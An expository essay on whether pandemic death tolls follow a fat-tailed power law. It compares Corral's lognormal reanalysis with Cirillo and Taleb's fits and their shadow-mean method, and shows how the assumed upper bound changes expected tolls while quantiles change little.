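Corral fitted a lognormal truncated at 1,000 deaths to all 72 tolls and got a σ of 3.6. Samples simulated from this lognormal matched the real data on every diagnostic. The log coefficient-of-variation test accepts a power law only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths. Once smaller epidemics are included, the lognormal fits significantly better. The simulated lognormal samples also passed the power-law test for about their 21 largest values on average, so the result for the real top 21 isn't evidence of a fat tail.

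The estimate of α also rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to above 1 at the highest thresholds. The fat-tailed generalized Pareto distribution that Cirillo and Taleb fitted produces much the same rise, so the rise is compatible with a fat tail, although Corral writes that it seems to contradict one. The fitted distribution's scale is 1.17 million, far above the 324,000 (ξ times the threshold) that the Hill estimator assumes, so Hill estimates make the tail look too fat until the threshold is well into the millions. The table compares estimates from the records with the typical estimate under each model.

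| Threshold (deaths) | Epidemics above it | α from the records | Typical α under the lognormal | Typical α under the generalized Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 43 | 0.34 | 0.35 | below the fitted range |
| 360,000 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 14 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 6.5 million | 7 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 30 million | 3 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Both models follow the records closely up to 6.5 million deaths. Only the last estimate of α is far from the fat-tailed model, but it is based on three epidemics and has a standard error of about 0.6. Rounding in the records matters more than the difference between the models. Four epidemics have a recorded toll of exactly 1 million, and counting them as exceedances raises the estimate at that threshold from 0.48 to 0.62. Corral is right that the data don't establish a fat tail, but the rise in α is not evidence against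 one.

Ioannidis and colleagues suggest another alternative, a gamma distribution fitted to the logarithms of the tolls. The tolls then follow a log-gamma distribution, which is itself fat-tailed. Its α also depends on the unit of measurement. Matching the mean and variance of the logarithms gives an α of about 1.4 if the tolls are in people and 0.6 if they are in thousands, so the mean is finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

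### Why α near one half is still plausible

Corral nevertheless thinks there are theoretical reasons to expect a fat tail. In the simplest model of contagion, a branching process, each infected person infects a random number of others, R on average. If R is below 1, large outbreaks are exponentially rare. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or keeps growing until something stops it. If R is exactly 1, the size of an outbreak has a fat tail with α = 1/2.

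When R = 1, the chance that an outbreak lasts more than n generations is roughly proportional to 1/n, and an outbreak that lasts that long typically infects a number of people proportional to n². Infecting more than x people therefore takes about √x generations, and the chance of lasting that long is proportional to x^(-1/2), so α = 1/2. If a fixed share of infected people die, deaths have the same α.

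Few diseases would have an R of exactly 1 by chance. But when an epidemic grows large, people act to contain it, which lowers R, and Corral suggests this could bring R close to 1. It would have to be very close, because in the standard version of the model, with R held at 0.99 from the start, the power law gives way to an exponential decline at around 20,000 infections. At 0.999, this happens at around 2 million.

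Some people infect far more others than average. If the number of people infected by one person has a fat tail with a parameter γ between 1 and 2, the outbreak size has a tail with α = 1/γ when R = 1. With γ = 1.5, α is 0.67, not far from Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. This mechanism could therefore produce a fat tail with an infinite mean, but Corral stresses that it doesn't strengthen the evidence from the 72 epidemics.

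### Deaths relative to population and duration

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a longer list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease into one epidemic, and ended the list in 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics. They also used a different measure, intensity, which is an epidemic's deaths divided by its duration and by the world's population when it began.

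They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics with an intensity above 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year. They estimated ξ at 1.40, so α is about 0.71. The large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 for ξ and a 95 percent interval of 0.56 to 0.98 for α, which just excludes a finite mean. The estimate hardly changed when they moved the threshold across a fortyfold range, and the fitted curve was robust to random changes of up to 50 percent in each intensity.

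This is better evidence for an α below 1 than the list of 72, but it concerns intensity, not the total toll. An epidemic that lasts four years kills about twice as many people as one that lasts two years at the same intensity. A good fit to a generalized Pareto distribution also doesn't rule out a wide lognormal.

The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues kept the distribution of intensity fixed and let the rate of new epidemics change. At the rate around 1918, an epidemic at least as intense as the Spanish flu would occur about once every 91 years. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, it would occur about once every 400 years, and one at least as intense as COVID-19 about once every 59 years. The published intervals for the last two estimates, 332 to 489 years and 55 to 64 years, are too narrow because they account for errors in the recorded intensities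 but not for the sampling error in ξ.

A reader who had analyzed the same data differently reported, in a comment on the online essay *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, that a power law with a cutoff fitted well. It gave much lower probabilities for the worst pandemics, which the reader thought were too rare in the data for a pure power law. Such a shortage is hard to establish, because under the model of Marani and colleagues a set of 395 epidemics would include, on average, only about 1.4 as intense as the Spanish flu, and about a quarter of such sets would include none.

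*Estimated future mortality from pathogens of epidemic and pandemic potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, simulates pandemics instead of fitting a tail to historical tolls. It estimates an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics and 26,000 from viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. It puts the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent, or once in 33 to 50 years. Marani and colleagues estimate a somewhat lower frequency, though the two studies define a comparable event differently.

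Historical averages are much less stable. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a 2025 critique, examines a widely used figure of 3.3 million deaths a year, which is calculated from outbreaks since 1918, with deaths scaled to the 2020 population. Starting in 1921 instead would exclude the Spanish flu and reduce the average almost tenfold, to roughly 350,000.

### The failed forecasts of COVID-19

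Ioannidis and colleagues wrote mainly about the poor record of COVID-19 forecasts, and selection bias was a small part of their argument. In an earlier statement, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) cited projections that New York State might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. On April 10, when the number of patients in intensive care fell for the first time, 18,569 people were in hospital there with the virus. Another model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died.

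Short-term forecasts also did badly. The longer paper compares four models that predicted each US state's deaths for the following day. In most states, their predictions came within 10 percent of the actual number less than a fifth of the time. Only one model's 95 percent intervals contained the actual number nearly as often as they should have. Ioannidis also describes his own failed forecast that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 people in the United States that season. The death count had passed 116,000 by late June.

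Some of the failures were less clear than they looked in June. Ashish Jha of Harvard predicted that US deaths would pass 200,000 in September. The paper's table lists this prediction as failed because daily deaths had fallen below the rate Jha assumed, but the death toll did pass 200,000 that September.

None of this is evidence about α, because the forecasts concerned the course of one epidemic over days or months, while α describes how total tolls vary between epidemics. But one of the causes that Ioannidis and colleagues list, that small errors in a variable can produce very large errors in the forecast when a model exponentiates that variable, is relevant because uncertain growth can also produce a fat tail, as explained earlier.

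Both sides agree that a single number is a poor forecast of a pandemic, and Ioannidis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole predictive distribution. The two sides disagree about what to do as evidence arrives. Ioannidis and colleagues accept drastic precautions at the start, when 50 million deaths are possible, but want governments to revise them as they learn how lethal the disease is. They also want extreme scenarios considered for the harms of the precautions, and cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. Taleb and colleagues reply that waiting for better data leads to more deaths, and that learning about a disease may change the scale of the pandemic but not its tail.

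That last claim is too strong for a disease that is well understood. If a disease kills 1 percent of the people it infects, infecting all 8 billion people once would kill about 80 million, whatever value of α is estimated from past plagues. The disease could mutate, as Taleb and colleagues point out, so a forecaster should allow some chance of a higher death rate. An α estimated from many epidemics is most useful before anyone knows which disease will come next.

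### What the choice of tail does to a forecast

COVID-19 had killed about a million people when Corral first submitted the reanalysis. As a mathematical exercise, Corral asked what final toll to expect from an epidemic that has already killed that many. The expected toll is about 21 million from the historical records, 109 million from the lognormal and infinite from a power law with α below 1. The table adds other forecasts from the same records and models. It uses Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto fit as the power law and ignores the limit set by the world's population.

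| Final toll, given at least 1 million deaths | The 18 recorded epidemics | Lognormal | Generalized Pareto, α = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.1 million | 4.5 million | 4.2 million |
| Chance of more than 10 million | 28% | 33% | 30% |
| Chance of more than 100 million | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Chance of more than 1 billion | none recorded | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Mean | 21 million | 109 million | infinite |

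The two models give almost the same median and the same chances of exceeding 10 million and 100 million deaths. The choice between them therefore matters little to a forecaster who reports these numbers, but it matters a great deal to one who reports the mean.

Neither of the finite means is reliable. The figure from the records depends heavily on the Black Death, which accounts for about 40 percent of the deaths in the 18 epidemics. Corral got the 109 million by averaging a million simulated draws from the lognormal, a method that tends to give too low a figure because even that many draws usually miss the largest values. The exact formula, with the published parameters, gives about 127 million. More than half of that comes from outcomes in which the death toll exceeds the world's population, so the lognormal's mean is finite but no more realistic than the power law's.

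## Pandemic deaths: an expected toll when the fitted mean is infinite

No pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll is finite. The power law that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to the largest epidemics, with α about 0.62, has an infinite mean because it gives some probability to tolls of 10 billion, 100 billion and beyond. A forecaster who wants an expected toll from such a fit has to decide how the tail ends, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

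### Cutting the power law off at a maximum

The simplest choice is to stop the power law at a largest possible toll H. Take a Pareto tail above a threshold u, delete everything beyond H, and divide by 1 − (u/H)^α so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the density by x and integrating from u to H gives

mean = u × [α/(1 − α)] × [(H/u)^(1-α) − 1] / [1 − (u/H)^α].

With u = 200,000, H = 8 billion and α = 1/1.62, or 0.617, H/u is 40,000 and 40,000^0.383 is 57.9. The last denominator is almost exactly 1, so the mean is about 200,000 × 1.61 × 56.9, or 18 million.

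When H is far above u, the mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1-α). Doubling H raises the mean by about 30 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it by a factor of 2.4. If α were 1.5, the mean would be about 600,000, and doubling H would raise it by only 0.15 percent. The bound therefore affects the mean most when α is below 1, because rare tolls near H then account for much of it.

### The dual variable and the shadow mean

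Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, took a different approach to the same problem with war deaths. They transformed the data so that the upper limit disappeared, and later used the method for banks' losses and epidemics. For epidemics it works as follows:

1. Choose a lower limit L of 1,000 deaths and an upper limit H of 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020.
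2. Replace each toll y with z = L − H log((H − y)/(H − L)), which they call the dual variable.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of z above a threshold u.
4. Convert back to deaths with y = H − (H − L)e^(-(z-L)/H), and calculate the mean.

For tolls far below H, z is almost the same as y, so the recorded tolls hardly change. As y approaches H, z grows without limit. A toll of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll of 99 percent becomes 35 billion. z can therefore have an infinite mean while y has a finite one.

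If z exceeds the threshold by w, then y = H − (H − u)e^(-w/H). Averaging this over a generalized Pareto distribution with scale β gives

shadow mean = u + (H − u) e^c c^α Γ(1 − α, c), with c = αβ/H,

where Γ(a, c) is the integral of t^(a-1)e^(-t) from c to infinity. The name refers to the fact that this mean isn't directly visible in the data. When c is small, the formula is close to a constant times H^(1-α), so the shadow mean depends on the bound in the same way as the mean of the truncated Pareto.

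For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. After including the smaller epidemics, they get an overall mean of 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

These figures look too low even if the method is right. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) reports a typo in the formula published with the epidemic data and uses the version from *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016). Both versions use a scale σ = β(k/n)^ξ, where k of the n observations exceed the threshold. With 25 of 72 epidemics, σ is about 212,000, while the fitted β is 1.17 million. σ is the scale of a distribution for all 72 epidemics, so it can't give the mean of the 25 largest, but using it reproduces the published 20.1 million almost exactly.

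With β, the mean above the threshold is about 57 million deaths. Multiplying that by 25/72 and adding the contribution from smaller epidemics gives an overall mean of about 20 million. The published figure of 7 million comes from applying the factor of 25/72 twice.

The 2016 paper tested the method on 1,000 simulated losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, truncated at 100 and 100 million. The true mean was 5,940, the sample mean was 3,516, and the shadow mean was 5,922. The sample mean's error is typical of such data, but the shadow mean was accurate partly by luck. With the true α and scale, the formula gives about 6,880, which is 16 percent too high, but α was estimated at 0.82, which lowered the result.

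### Too much probability near extinction

That excess comes from the transformation, which moves all the probability that the power law assigns to tolls above H to tolls between 63 and 100 percent of H. Corral shows that the density of y then rises without limit as y approaches H, roughly like 1/(H − y). With α = 0.617, 31 percent of the epidemics that kill more than half of humanity would kill more than 99 percent, and 20 percent would leave fewer than one survivor in 10,000. If the power law stopped at H, only about 1 percent of those epidemics would kill more than 99 percent. Corral calls the transformed distribution "unphysical", and nothing known about epidemics supports such a concentration near H. It also greatly affects the result, since nearly half of the 57 million comes from epidemics that kill more than half of humanity.

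Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, recommend the transformation because it is smooth, whereas a truncated density drops abruptly to zero. When the bound is distant, their method gives a higher mean than truncation does, although they write that truncation gives the higher mean, particularly when α is below 1. The shadow mean is then Γ(2 − α)/α times the truncated mean, where Γ is the ordinary gamma function, and this ratio is 1.44 at α = 0.617.

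A third option is to leave the power law unchanged below H and put all the remaining probability at exactly H. This makes sense for a bank worth $10 billion, the example in the 2016 paper, because a loss of $15 billion would ruin it just as a loss of $10 billion would. The same reasoning doesn't apply to epidemics, because a death toll can't exceed the population, so there are no larger tolls to count as H.

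Corral's broader objection is that infinitely many transformations would serve the same purpose. Applying the logarithmic formula to y^k instead of y gives a mean of 3.9 million at k = 0.1, 11.7 million at k = 0.25 and 20.7 million at k = 0.5. The transformation with k = 0.1 is a poor alternative, though, because it changes the recorded data drastically. It gives the Black Death a dual value of about 2.65 billion, and a tail fitted to the results would no longer have α = 0.62.

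The table compares other ways to end the tail, all for epidemics above 200,000 deaths. Corral's figures are for an exact Pareto distribution above that threshold. The last column applies the same endings to the generalized Pareto distribution that Cirillo and Taleb fitted, with β = 1.17 million. An exponential decline at θ multiplies the density by e^(-x/θ).

| How the tail ends | Mean, exact Pareto | Mean, generalized Pareto |
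|---|---|---|
| Exponential decline at 80 million | 2.7 million | 5.2 million |
| Exponential decline at 800 million | 6.6 million | 14 million |
| Exponential decline at 8 billion | 16 million | 35 million |
| Truncation at 8 billion | 18 million | 40 million |
| Logarithmic transformation, H = 8 billion | 27 million | 58 million |
| Remaining probability placed at 8 billion | 30 million | 65 million |

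The first row is also hard to reconcile with the records, because under either model a set of 25 such epidemics would have less than a 5 percent chance of including one as deadly as the listed Black Death. The mismatch is smaller if the Black Death killed closer to 40 million people, as newer figures suggest. Even without the first row, the means in the last column differ by a factor of more than four.

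Cirillo and Taleb appear not to have published a reply to Corral. In earlier papers, they argue that their conclusions hold as long as H has the right order of magnitude. In the war study, raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean from 36.9 to 40.4 million. This addresses the concern about the exact population figure, but not about the shape of the tail below that figure.

### Finite-size scaling

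Corral would prefer to use finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics. Physicists often study events whose sizes would follow a power law in an infinitely large system. In a real system, the power law breaks down at some size because the system is finite. Finite-size scaling describes this by multiplying the power-law density by a factor G(x/D^d), where x is the event size and D is the width of the system. G is nearly constant for events much smaller than D^d and falls quickly for larger ones. The mean then grows like D^d raised to the power 1 − α, so D^d takes the place of H.

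The exponent d depends on how thoroughly an epidemic fills the space it spreads through. In the branching model described earlier, where each person infects one other on average, the largest outbreaks in a tree of contacts D generations deep grow like D². The number of people in the tree grows exponentially with D, so even the largest outbreaks reach only a tiny share of them. If real epidemics behave similarly, the power law ends far below the world's population, which Corral considers "a rather bad upper bound".

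A cut-off far below the population may be realistic for many diseases, but it isn't safe to assume one for the worst diseases. The historical list puts the Black Death's toll at 35 percent of the people alive at the time and the Plague of Justinian's at 29 percent. Even if the Black Death killed only 37.5 million people, that was nearly a tenth of humanity.

Finite-size scaling also can't yet produce an expected toll. To estimate d, researchers would need the location of each death so that they could compare the distribution of tolls across regions of different sizes. Historical records don't contain these locations. Computer simulations could replace the missing data only if they used a model that scales the way real epidemics do, and nobody knows which model does. Corral concludes that "it is pointless to try to calculate" the moments and that forecasters should use other measures of risk.

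### Whether the data can show where the tail ends

Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, examine Germany's yearly flood losses from 1980 to 2013 as a percentage of the value of its buildings. The 15 largest losses bend away from the straight line that an exact Pareto tail would follow on their plot. A truncated Pareto fitted to the data gives an estimated maximum loss of 0.28 percent of the value of the buildings. They also describe tails that bend more gradually, for example because insurers inspect the largest claims more closely. Governments' efforts to contain large epidemics could have a similar effect.

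For epidemics, the tail's possible endings hardly differ below about a billion deaths. Corral calculates that a list of 72 epidemics has only about a 1 percent chance of including a toll above that level. This is too low, because it assumes a Pareto tail that starts at 1,000 deaths, which would put only 4 percent of epidemics above 200,000 deaths, while 35 percent of those on the actual list are above it. The generalized Pareto fit gives a chance of about 25 percent. But the absence of such a toll from the list is still almost no evidence about how the tail ends, partly because fewer than a billion people were alive during most of the period.

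Scaling each toll to today's population, based on the share of people who died at the time, brings the data much closer to the limit. The Black Death becomes 2.7 billion deaths and the Plague of Justinian 2.2 billion. The average over the 72 epidemics rises from 4.9 million to about 85 million, a larger change than any in the table. A forecaster also has to decide whether to treat a medieval plague's toll as a number of deaths or as a share of the population. Scaling is reasonable if a disease would spread as widely today as it did then, but it ignores improvements in medicine and sanitation.

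### Reporting the mean with its assumptions

Forecasters can still report an expected toll if they give it for several bounds and several ways of ending the tail. They should report quantiles alongside it, since quantiles depend much less on these choices. The table uses the generalized Pareto fit, truncated at different levels, for an epidemic that has passed 200,000 deaths.

| Largest possible toll | Median | Level exceeded 10% of the time | Chance of more than 100 million | Mean |
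|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 1.7 million | 25 million | 3.5% | 16 million |
| 4 billion | 1.7 million | 28 million | 4.3% | 30 million |
| 8 billion | 1.7 million | 28 million | 4.5% | 40 million |
| No limit | 1.7 million | 30 million | 4.8% | infinite |

Raising the limit from 800 million to 8 billion multiplies the mean by 2.5 but leaves the median unchanged to two digits and raises the 10 percent level by only about 15 percent. Bank losses show the same pattern. When Cirillo and Taleb halved the bound for one business line from 100 to 50 billion, the 99 percent quantile fell by 0.005 percent but the expected shortfall fell by 13 percent.

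Only quantiles well below H are insensitive to it. The level that one in 1,000 of these epidemics would exceed is in the billions, and it depends on how the tail ends almost as much as the mean does. Even quantiles well below H depend strongly on the estimated tail. If β stays at 1.17 million and there is no upper limit, raising ξ from 0.60 to 2.64, the ends of its 95 percent interval, raises the level that one in 10 epidemics would exceed from 6 million to 194 million deaths.
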